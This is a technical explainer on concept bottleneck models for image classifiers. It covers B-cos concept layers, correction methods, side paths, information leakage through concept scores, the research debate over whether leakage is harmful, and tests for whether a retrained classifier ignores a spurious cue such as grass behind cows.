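The exact sums come from a special type of layer called B-cos. A unit in this layer has a weight vector w of length 1, no added constant, and the output

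(w · x) |cos(w, x)|^(B−1).

With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. For this input, the unit gives the same output as an ordinary linear unit with weights (0.6, 0). A chain of such layers therefore reduces to one set of weights for each image. Multiplying each concept's activation by its weight gives that concept's contribution to the class score, and these contributions add up to the whole score.

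Adding the autoencoder to the B-cos network reduced its ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their contributions, the class score fell faster than when they ordered them by other measures of importance. In one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after they removed just a few concepts, which contributed to every decision.

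The FaCT networks had 8,192 or 16,384 discovered concepts, some of which are hard to name. One network labelled a photograph of a basketball game "volleyball". Automatic naming called one of the concepts involved "balls" and another "jerseys", but it called a concept that seemed to show limbs "flexible". A wrong name doesn't change the sum, but a team that wants to suppress grass still has to find every concept that responds to it.

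The guarantee also requires a B-cos network. A team with an ordinary classifier would have to replace or convert it first, whereas a post-hoc concept layer works with almost any backbone.

### Correcting a concept model and copying the correction back

A team may want to correct its classifier without giving up the original architecture. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, use a concept model as a temporary tool for this. Their method, CBM-HNMU, works as follows:

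1. It finds classes that the original network often confuses on validation images, such as "sword lily" and "bougainvillea".
2. An existing algorithm extracts visual patterns from the network's activations for each image. CLIP compares these patterns with phrases from a language model, and the average similarity to a phrase is its concept score.
3. A linear head learns to reproduce the network's outputs for the confused classes from these scores.
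4. The method ranks concepts by how much they lower the score of the correct class or raise that of a wrong one, and sets the weights of the most harmful concepts to zero.
5. The original network trains to match the corrected outputs for the confused classes and its own earlier outputs for all others.

In the example of the two flowers, the method removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", and the network then correctly classified a sword lily it had misidentified. Accuracy gains across six networks averaged about one percentage point. The largest was on CIFAR-10, from 80.92 to 83.56 per cent.

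Choosing the harmful concepts explains only part of this. Xiong and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly chosen concepts on three datasets:

| Network and dataset | Original | Random concepts removed | Harmful concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% |
| NFResNet50, birds | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% |
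| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
| ViT-Small, birds | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% |

Removing random concepts achieved about two fifths of the total gain. One possible reason is that the last step trains the network on validation images, which it had not trained on before.

The method is also poorly suited to the grass problem. If 95 per cent of the cows in the validation images stand on grass, "grass" mostly raises the score of the correct class, so it will be ranked as helpful. A person would have to select it by hand or provide validation images without this correlation.

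### A frozen or a trained backbone

Koh and colleagues' results suggest that training the backbone makes concept scores more accurate. On the birds, their concept models predicted the concepts with an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for linear classifiers on an ordinary network's activations. On the X-rays, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for the concept models and 0.72 for the linear classifiers.

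A frozen backbone needs far fewer labels, and the task loss can't change what its activations mean. But it keeps the original network's flaws. If its activations barely distinguish horns from ears, no linear layer on top can separate them well. Xiong and colleagues similarly criticize post-hoc models because editing them can't correct biases in the backbone.

The choice of backbone can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested concept layers on four frozen backbones with ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With ResNet, the best concept model reached 90.12 per cent accuracy, 1.2 points below an ordinary linear classifier on the same activations. With the stronger Perception Encoder, the best reached 96.14 per cent, only 0.4 points below. Adding a concept layer may therefore reduce class accuracy less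 as backbones improve.

A large backbone trained on varied images is a reasonable starting point for the cow classifier if it passes the earlier checks for "horns", "udder" and the other concepts. Training the backbone makes more sense if it fails those checks and the team has concept labels for many cows on other ground.

### Linear or non-linear parts

If the concept layer C and the head H are both linear, the class scores for activations a are H(Ca) = (HC)a, so the two layers together are a single linear classifier. Tapli and colleagues call this the "linearity problem" and argue that such a model bypasses its concepts.

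That conclusion is too strong for short lists. If the backbone outputs 512 activations and the list has 20 concepts, the head can use only 20 directions, and any information outside them is lost. The problem arises when the list is long enough to preserve nearly all the information in the activations. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* cites evidence that this can happen once there are about half as many concepts as activations, if the head can use every concept.

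Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear step into the concept layer. With meaningless strings as concepts, their non-linear model lost about 25 points of accuracy on ImageNet100, while the linear model kept its high accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a better indicator of whether the concept list suits the task when the layer is non-linear. A non-linear unit can still detect the wrong thing, and it is harder to see how much each activation contributes to the unit's score.

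The change also reduces accuracy when the concepts are sensible. Training the head to imitate an ordinary linear classifier, as well as to predict the true classes, recovers some of the loss. It raised accuracy from 82.27 to 85.47 per cent on ImageNet100, where the ordinary classifier reached 91.30, and from 33.64 to 35.44 per cent on Places365, a collection of scenes. This is risky if the ordinary classifier is biased, because imitating a model that relies on grass rewards the new head for relying on grass too.

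A linear head is easy to read, but it cannot represent some rules. Suppose a farm wants to flag animals that have either an ear tag or a collar, but not both. A linear head with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive, and b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be negative. The sum of each pair is w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no such head exists.

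A small network as the head can learn this rule, but its weights no longer show how each concept affects the class. On the X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that a linear head was about as accurate as a three-layer one before any corrections, but improved less when people corrected the concepts. The researchers could not explain why. A linear head is still the better default for finding and removing grass, unless the classes depend on combinations of concepts.

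### Hard or soft scores, and how many concepts

A soft score can be any number, such as 0.83, while a hard score is either 0 or 1. Soft scores preserve the model's uncertainty, but they leave much more room for leakage.

When Koh and colleagues gave the head soft scores as probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unrestricted numbers, the jointly trained bird model's error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent, but corrections worked better.

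Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several designs with complete and shortened concept lists. Their own model has extra units for information that the list omits. In another, the concept embedding model, each concept has two vectors computed from the image, v₁ for "present" and v₀ for "absent". With a concept score of c, the head receives cv₁ + (1 − c)v₀. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CUB and on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs:

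| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scores | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Marcou and colleagues' extra units | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear head on the true concept labels | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

Hard scores reduced accuracy little or not at all when the concept list was complete, but with nine concepts for 50 animals, accuracy was 24 points lower than the ordinary network's. The embedding model lost almost no accuracy, but it did much better than a linear head given the nine true labels. Most of that difference must come from information in the vectors that the labels don't contain.

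Wrong concept predictions can also lower accuracy. With the shortened bird list, the 22 true labels gave 84.9 per cent accuracy, while the model with hard scores reached 47.9 per cent, so wrong predictions lowered its accuracy more than the missing concepts did. A longer list can also reduce the effect of these errors, because several concepts may identify the same species and one wrong score then matters less.

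The length of the concept list and the number of concepts used in each decision are separate choices. A class such as "cow" may need many concepts to cover views from the front, side and back, though any one photograph shows only a few. A fairly long list with a sparse head is a sensible compromise, but someone still has to read the full list and look for cues such as grass.

### A path around the concept layer

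When the list omits something important, a team can add a side path that carries other information from the backbone to the head. The hybrid version of *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* first trains the concept layer and its head as usual. It then freezes both and trains a linear function r of the activations to correct the remaining errors:

class scores = head(concept scores) + r(activations).

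Because the team trains r last, r doesn't change the concepts' weights, and the team can remove it to measure the accuracy of the concepts alone. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison on aircraft images, an ordinary network reached 64.63 per cent accuracy, a concept model 56.31 per cent and a post-hoc model with a side path 64.45 per cent.

However, a side path is the least safe of these options for removing a spurious cue, because r can still use the backbone's activations for grass after someone sets the weight of "grass" to zero. Koh and colleagues likewise object that any side path may still respond to a concept that someone has just corrected.

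*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* tries to limit reliance on the side path during training. It computes each prediction twice, once normally and once with the path's output replaced by something that doesn't depend on the image, and adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the two. Without this penalty, models often used the side path even when the concepts were sufficient. In a linear model that predicts "young" in celebrity portraits, the penalty shifted much of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair" and lowered accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent.

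A linear head works against this penalty when the task needs combinations of concepts. In the ear-tag example, the side path could supply "tag without collar" and "collar without tag", and the head would only have to add them. The same effect appeared in the paper's experiment on adding two handwritten digits. Models with a linear head were accurate only when they depended on the side path, while models with a richer head could be accurate without it. A head that is easier to read can therefore make the whole model less dependent on its named concepts.

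Marcou and colleagues let corrections change the side path as well. Their model predicts a joint normal distribution for the concept scores and the extra units, including how they vary together. When someone changes the concept scores from their predicted means μ_c to z_c, the mean of the extra units becomes

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where Σ_cc is the covariance of the concept scores and Σ_rc their covariance with the extra units. For one concept with a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with an extra unit, raising the score by 4 raises that unit by 2. An additional loss trains the model to predict the right class after all concepts have been corrected.

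This loss is important when the side path is large. On the shortened bird list with 500 extra units, correcting the concepts clearly improved accuracy with the loss but hardly improved it without. With 20 extra units, corrections helped with or without the loss. These results show that the head responds to true concept values, but not that the extra units ignore the background.

### Removing a concept and retraining

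*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) shows that setting the weight of a concept such as "grass" to zero can make the classifier worse, even though the visible weights of a concept layer make this edit easy. Other concepts, such as "meadow" or even "tail", may still carry information about grass. The head may also have learned too little about horns and udders to perform well without grass.

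Their method, CBDebug, continues after a person has marked the unwanted concepts:

1. It records the scores of the marked concepts for every training image.
2. It makes a copy of these records and shuffles the class labels, which breaks the link between class and concept. A small classifier then estimates the probability η that a record with a given class and given scores comes from the shuffled copy. The image's weight is η / (1 − η).
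3. It alters images with low weights by mixing in pictures of marked concepts, and leaves the class label unchanged.
4. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

The earlier collection of 1,000 cows and 1,000 other animals shows what the weights do. If the "grass" scores are perfect and the small classifier estimates the probabilities exactly, the result is:

| Photographs | Number | Weight of each | Weighted number |
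|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 950 | 0.61 | 575 |
| Cows on other ground | 50 | 8.50 | 425 |
| Other animals on grass | 200 | 2.88 | 575 |
| Other animals on other ground | 800 | 0.53 | 425 |

After weighting, grass is equally common behind cows and behind other animals, so it no longer helps to predict the class. But 50 photographs account for almost half the total weight of the cow photographs, which can make training unstable. The altered images are meant to reduce this instability, but for cows on grass they help only if the marked concepts include other backgrounds, such as "sand", because mixing more grass into a meadow changes little.

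Enouen and Galhotra asked six people to mark unwanted concepts in two kinds of model. One was a post-hoc concept model, and the other was PIP-Net, which discovers typical image patches and uses them as concepts. The test sets were Waterbirds and MetaShift, both of which link classes to misleading surroundings. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the worst combination of class and background:

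| Version | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Concepts removed | 13.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| Removed, then weighting only | 55.6 | 87.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Removing concepts alone hurt the post-hoc models, which had only about 10 to 30 concepts, and slightly helped PIP-Net, which had 100 to 200. Ordinary retraining on the biased images often brought the problem back. In one post-hoc model, after people removed "beach" and "forest", retraining replaced them with "water" and "bamboo". After CBDebug, the most important concepts described the birds.

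The improvement on Waterbirds is large but uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for the post-hoc model. Weighting alone did slightly better there, so adding the altered images does not always help. When a language model, rather than people, marked the concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent.

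CBDebug uses concept scores instead of requiring someone to record the background of every photograph. If the "grass" unit also responds to cows, a photograph of a cow on sand gets a high grass score, so it receives too little weight. The team should test that unit on photographs of cows away from grass before using its scores to weight the photographs.

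## How a concept layer can carry information its names do not mention

A concept score can be right about its own concept in every photograph and still carry information about something else.

Suppose a concept layer gives "yellow belly" a score of 0.9 for every goldfinch and 0.8 for every yellow warbler. Both scores are correct, because both birds have yellow bellies. A head that computes 100 × score − 85 gets 5 for the goldfinch and −5 for the warbler, which correspond to probabilities of 99.3 and 0.7 per cent that the bird is a goldfinch. The head therefore separates the two species using a concept they share.

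Joint training encourages this gap between the scores. With −log(score) as the concept loss, the two scores give an average loss of 0.164, compared with 0.105 if both were 0.9. But the gap reduces the class loss from 0.693, the value for guessing between two species, to 0.007. It therefore lowers the total loss unless the weight λ of the concept loss is above about 12. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.89 and the head's weight is 1,000, the gap lowers the total loss unless λ is above 120.

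### Leakage about the class and about other concepts

Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. If the two species are equally common, the label "yellow belly" gives 0 bits of information about the species and the concept score gives 1 bit. This is an example of task leakage, which means that I(ĉ; y) is greater than I(c; y), where ĉ is the concept score, c is the true label and y is the class.

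Inter-concept leakage means that a concept's score carries more information about another concept than the first concept's label does. If the "horns" score is 0.9 for horned cows on grass and 0.8 for horned cows on sand, it also encodes the ground. If someone sets the weight of "grass" to zero, the classifier can still use information about the ground through the "horns" score.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure both kinds with formulas from earlier work by Parisini and colleagues. For concept i, task leakage is

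max(0, (I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y)),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone sees the score. For the two birds this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. Inter-concept leakage compares I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) with I(c_i; c_j) in the same way and divides by √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)). These measures can be too strict. If goldfinches simply have brighter bellies than warblers, a higher score is a reasonable description of the belly, but the yes-or-no label omits brightness and the formula counts the difference as leakage.

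Soft scores allow leakage, and joint training encourages it, most strongly when the list of concepts is incomplete, as in the earlier example of the "tail" score for cows and horses.

A head that is too simple for the task has a similar effect even with a complete list. The earlier farm wanted to flag animals with either an ear tag or a collar but not both, and no linear head can compute this from correct yes-or-no labels. It can do so from the following scores, all of which are on the correct side of 0.5:

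| Animal | "Ear tag" score | "Collar" score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear tag only | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Collar only | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head only has to flag every sum above 1.3. Each score now depends on the other concept as well as its own.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, reports that jointly trained bird models encode extra information, beyond what the concept names describe, in very similar ways from run to run. Most of this information is in the units for concepts whose labels rarely vary, perhaps because those units have little else to represent.

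### Random scores can do the work of named ones

A concept layer can also leak information without being trained to. For example, Schmalwasser and colleagues used random mixtures of activations as concept scores, and a head can recover the original activations from enough of these mixtures.

The earlier photograph has activations (2, 3), and its head computes the cow score as a₁ + 2a₂ = 8. Suppose someone picks random weights for two new scores and labels them "horns" and "udder":

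- "horns" = 0.5a₁ − a₂ = −2
- "udder" = 2a₁ + a₂ = 7

A new head that computes −1.2 × "horns" + 0.8 × "udder" gets 2.4 + 5.6 = 8. It also matches the original head on every other photograph, although both scores are unrelated to their names.

The general construction makes three assumptions:

1. The activations vary in only m directions. Formally, a = Uz, where a has d entries, z has m entries, and the columns of U are m directions of length 1 at right angles to one another.
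2. The original head is linear. It computes the class scores Wa and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function.
3. The K concept scores are c = σ(Pa). P is a K × d matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, K is at least m, and σ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh.

The new head first undoes σ, which leaves Pa = PUz. The matrix PU has K rows and m columns, and because P is random, these columns are linearly independent with probability 1. The head can therefore solve for z by multiplying by the pseudoinverse (PU)†. It then computes a = Uz and applies W as before:

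h(c) = softmax(W U (PU)† σ⁻¹(c)).

The output is exactly the same as the original classifier's. In a standard post-hoc concept layer, σ leaves its input unchanged, so W U (PU)† is a single matrix and an ordinary linear head can apply it. If 512 activations vary in only 40 directions, 40 random scores are enough to reproduce the output.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface. To handle this, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which random mixtures approximately preserve the distances between points. The number of scores needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface but only with the logarithm of d. Recovering the activations may require a non-linear head. The argument shows that a suitable head exists, but not that training finds it.

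Schmalwasser and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They froze a ResNet-50 from CLIP, added random scores, and trained only a linear head, with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights. As they added more scores, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a concept layer, and a separate linear decoder reconstructed the activations with less error. They compared the random scores with named concepts from Broden, ConceptNet (a database of general knowledge) and the language model GPT-3. With the same number of scores, the named concepts gave only slightly higher accuracy. The results were similar on CUB, CIFAR-10 and Elements.

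The named scores may still have been meaningful, since good scores could lead to the same accuracy. Even correct concept scores don't rule out leakage. On Elements, a layer trained on the task's own pictures made no concept errors, but its trained head still scored 0.56 on an existing measure of leakage, on which the oracle head scores 0 by definition.

### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

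In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examine how much this happens on CUB, the field's standard dataset. Most CUB models train on Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels, which have one set for each species. The 200 sets are all different, which explains why a linear head that received the true labels always predicted the right species in Marcou and colleagues' comparison.

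In the original annotations, one person judged each photograph. These judgements match the species labels for only about 82 per cent of image-concept pairs, yet concept models predict the species labels with about 95 per cent accuracy. To do this, they must infer some concepts from the species, such as the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden.

When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the annotations for each photograph instead of the photograph itself, the best one identified the species 37.5 per cent of the time, whereas common concept models exceed 70 per cent. The 37.5 per cent is a rough reference, not a ceiling, because the annotations contain mistakes and a photograph shows shades of colour that yes-or-no labels omit.

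The extra information could bypass the concept scores or be inside them. To find out, the team trained a simple linear classifier on each model's scores and compared it with the model's own accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Training labels | Own accuracy | From its scores | From scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint concept layer | Per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Concept embeddings | Per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
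| Joint concept layer | Per photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept embeddings | Per photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

The embedding model represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, and it uses information that the scores lack. With labels for each photograph, a linear classifier on the vectors reached 68.6 per cent accuracy, so the vectors contain the missing information. In the joint model, the scores contain almost all the information the model uses.

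Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the image each score could depend on. They used BagNet, a type of network that computes each score from a single small patch, and trained it on the species-level concept labels:

| What each score can depend on | Concept labels right | Species from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
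| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels, with joint training on the species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

They conclude that most of the class information in the ResNet-50's scores comes from outside the local patch. Part of the drop may simply be due to more wrong labels, which make the species harder to identify. With 112 concepts, a fall in accuracy from 95.8 to 90.4 per cent raises the number of wrong labels per image from about five to about 11. The effect of joint training is better evidence of leakage, because the concepts became less accurate while the scores contained more information about the species.

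The audit also describes the 33-pixel model as carrying about as much class information as the annotations. The match is loose, because the same design reached 42.8 per cent with species labels but only 25.2 per cent with per-photograph labels.

A model limited to small image patches can still use the wrong patch to predict a concept. With concept labels assigned per species, the 33-pixel model's strongest response was near the head for 80 per cent of head concepts, but near the body for only 18 per cent of body concepts. It often used the head to predict the colour of the body, wings or tail, because the head identifies the species well. With labels assigned per photograph, the figures were 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts. The meaning of a concept score therefore depends on the labels as much as on the architecture.

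In the embedding model, blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered that concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases. Someone who looked only at the scores would have little idea why the prediction changed.

### Is leakage always a fault?

Saralajew and colleagues do not consider all of the extra accuracy a defect, and researchers disagree about whether to remove leakage at all.

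*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit can predict a concept while also encoding other information. The ordinary concept loss rewards the "yellow belly" unit for detecting yellow bellies but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. The paper proposes removing this extra information with a Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, in which each score should contain all the information about its concept and, once the concept is known, reveal nothing more about the image: I(ĉ_i; X | c_i) = 0. To approach this, training penalises differences between scores for images with the same concept label.

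They also question whether corrections make sense without this property. A person who wants to mark a belly as yellow in the bird model could set the score to 0.8 or 0.9, but either value also indicates the species to the head, so no value means only "yellow belly".

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, accepts that leakage exists but rejects the conclusion that it is always harmful. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model without leakage then loses accuracy. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, where R is the part of the representation that stays the same when someone corrects a concept:

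- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). R contains everything the image reveals about the class beyond the named concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). What concept i adds to the prediction is in C̄_i, the part that a correction changes. The subscript −i means all concepts except i.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an endpoint loss, which is the class loss after every concept score has its true value. If the head is flexible enough and corrections leave R alone, the lowest possible value of this loss is

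H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so minimising the loss maximises the information in R. There is no such proof for localisation. The paper suggests that localisation occurs because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a corrected score directly is simpler than storing the same information elsewhere.

The main experiment used 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A model with 500 unnamed units and the endpoint loss identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without such units. Both detected the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939, and the larger model benefited more from corrections. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights in the head for each species belonged to the same concepts in both models. The overlap was 4.45 between two independently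 trained models with different random starting points, and 2.01 without the endpoint loss.

These results show that a model can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections. They are weaker evidence that the two models use concepts in the same way, because the comparison includes only the five largest weights. If those five were each 1 and the 500 unnamed units each had a weight of 0.05, the unnamed weights would add up to 25, compared with 5 for the five largest.

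When the concept list is incomplete, a model with yes-or-no scores and no side path may often be wrong, but its answer still follows from those scores alone. Espinosa Zarlenga's further claim that no concept model can fully explain its predictions in this case therefore isn't quite right.

The more serious problem for the cow classifier is that sufficiency requires R to include grass if "grass" is missing from the list and predicts cows in the training photographs. The paper calls worries about spurious cues legitimate but sets them aside because they affect all neural networks.

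*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether benign leakage makes corrections safe. It defines the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as the average class loss after the corrections minus the average before, and proves that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is missed by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, if the concept prediction is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the unnamed part can lack only about 0.08 bits of information while the correction raises the squared error by any amount.

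This happens because a correction changes the concept score but not the unnamed units, so the head may receive a combination that was rare in training. The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that they are common. Its conflict with the earlier paper is limited, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage alone doesn't guarantee useful corrections, which also depend on the head.

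The experiments add more. In practice a person corrects a few concepts, not all of them, so Verghese and colleagues measured the harm after each step. They trained models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the endpoint loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but 91.2 per cent of the orders passed through a point where the loss was higher than at the start. They therefore added a second penalty,

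max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it),

averaged over random sets of earlier corrections. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4 per cent and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Class accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. The share of harmful orders sounds more alarming than it is, because it counts any increase at any step, however small.

Both sides accept that ordinary training allows leakage, that leakage can spoil corrections, and that changes to training can reduce the damage. The one factual question between them is whether the endpoint loss makes corrections safe, and the answer is now fairly clear. It does when someone corrects every concept, but often does not when they correct only some. The sides' remaining disagreement is about goals. Almudévar and colleagues want each score to represent only its concept, while Espinosa Zarlenga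 wants an accurate model that people can correct, even if its concepts explain only part of each answer.

The stricter goal is better for retraining a classifier to ignore grass. The experiments used to defend leakage took their test photographs from the same collection as their training photographs, where a leaked spurious cue would improve the results.

### What the remedies cost

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.8. Each unit can then carry only one bit, but eight such units have 256 possible combinations, enough to distinguish 200 species. In the audit, rounding removed only 0.6 points of class information from the joint model trained on species labels and 5.1 points from the one trained on labels per photograph. Marcou and colleagues' results showed that rounding also lowers accuracy sharply when the concept list is short.

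Independent training doesn't expose the head to the gaps between scores, so the head can't learn to exploit them. This lowers accuracy, which was 47.6 per cent in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment. The backbone can still use grass to detect "horns", because nothing in this procedure checks where a score comes from. Independent training is still a good starting point for the cow classifier, as long as the concept labels describe each photograph and not just the species.

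A penalty on information discourages leakage and still allows joint training. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise the total information that the concept layer holds about the image while preserving what it holds about the class. This should remove irrelevant detail, but it may leave task leakage in place because that leakage is information about the class. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty is more specific because it compares images with the same concept label.

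Moreau and colleagues penalise task leakage directly in their model, f-CBM, by adding the square of (I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y) to the joint training cost function. They estimate the mutual information from smooth curves fitted to the scores, so that training can use its gradient, and they raise the penalty gradually so that the model learns the concepts first. The square means that scores with too little information about the class are penalised as well.

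They also replace the linear head with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer, which learns a curve for each pair of concept and class and adds the results. People can still read these curves. In a classifier for news articles, for example, a higher score for the concept "championships" raises the score for the class "Sports" only up to a point. On these articles, the new head halved the error in the concept scores and reduced task leakage by 30 per cent. The penalty reduced task leakage by 73 per cent and lowered accuracy only from 98.2 to 98.0 per cent.

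The results for 15 bird species are more mixed. An ordinary network reached 91.3 per cent accuracy with the smaller version of CLIP and 95.8 per cent with the larger one:

| Backbone and method | Accuracy | Error in concept scores | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, independent training | 66.2% | 0.121 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| Smaller CLIP, f-CBM | 79.3% | 0.200 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
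| Larger CLIP, independent training | 72.3% | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Larger CLIP, f-CBM | 85.3% | 0.273 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

f-CBM was 13 points more accurate with both backbones, but its concept scores were worse, and with the larger backbone it leaked more than independent training did. The models also received a text description of each bird, which Moreau and colleagues had generated from its concept labels. A classifier that sees only photographs would have a harder task.

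The penalty is computed on each score separately, so small leaks can add up across scores. If each score leaks 2.6 per cent of the information needed to identify the class and these pieces don't overlap, 39 scores are enough to identify it completely. The richer head doesn't remove every cause of leakage either, because it only adds up one curve per concept. Like a linear head, it can't compute the rule "ear tag or collar but not both" from correct yes-or-no scores.

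A team can instead give the missing information its own side path and measure how much the model uses it. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* offers one such measure, the share of images that keep their predicted class without the path. With 1,000 test images, the paper's inequality gives a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, not the two points in its example.

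*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures the share of predictive power that comes from the concepts. If the concepts contribute 0.6 and the side path 0.2, the share is 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent. To raise this share, the paper uses dropout, which switches off random units of the side path during training and so slows the path's learning.

Both measures count any information in the concept scores as use of the concepts. A model that encodes the species in its "yellow belly" score and doesn't use the side path would get a perfect result on both, so a team also has to measure leakage in the scores.

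## Testing whether the retrained model relies on the concepts

Retraining lowers the quantity in the concept loss, so a low value afterwards mainly shows that the optimisation worked. In earlier examples, sensitivity scores and relevance maps improved much more than the network's reliance on the right evidence.

The TCAV score is an unreliable test even when nobody has trained on it, partly because it depends on the layer. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, "cross" counted for a class in one layer and against it in a neighbouring layer, although the concept vectors in every layer recognised shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy. They rated agreement between layers from 0 (an even split) to 1 (all layers agree). The average was 0.84 for synthetic pictures and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 on photographs, but 23 and 14 per cent of the ratings, respectively, were 0.5 or lower, meaning that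 at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. A team that reports only one layer could unknowingly pick one that makes its results look better.

The TCAV score can also miss an improvement. In one experiment in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), RR-ClArC and P-ClArC raised accuracy on biased test images and reduced the relevance of the artefact, but hardly changed the TCAV score.

### The order of the tests

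It makes sense to test the classifier's answers before examining its internals. If it fails that first test, it needs more work regardless of the other results, but the other tests can help find the cause.

| Test | What it measures | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Photographs that break the link | Accuracy for each combination of class and cue | Cows on beaches do about as well as cows in meadows, with no loss elsewhere |
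| 2. Edited photographs | Change in the class score when one concept changes | Replacing sand with grass matters no more than replacing it with gravel |
| 3. Interventions | Response of the class to the concept scores | Correcting scores raises accuracy, and changing "grass" has no effect |
| 4. Shuffled concept labels | Whether class information can bypass the concepts' meaning | Accuracy falls to chance |
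| 5. Locality | Which part of the image a concept score depends on | The "horns" score changes when the horns disappear, but not when the ground does |
| 6. Joint audit | How much of a layer's variation goes with each concept | "Grass" has a share near zero at the output |
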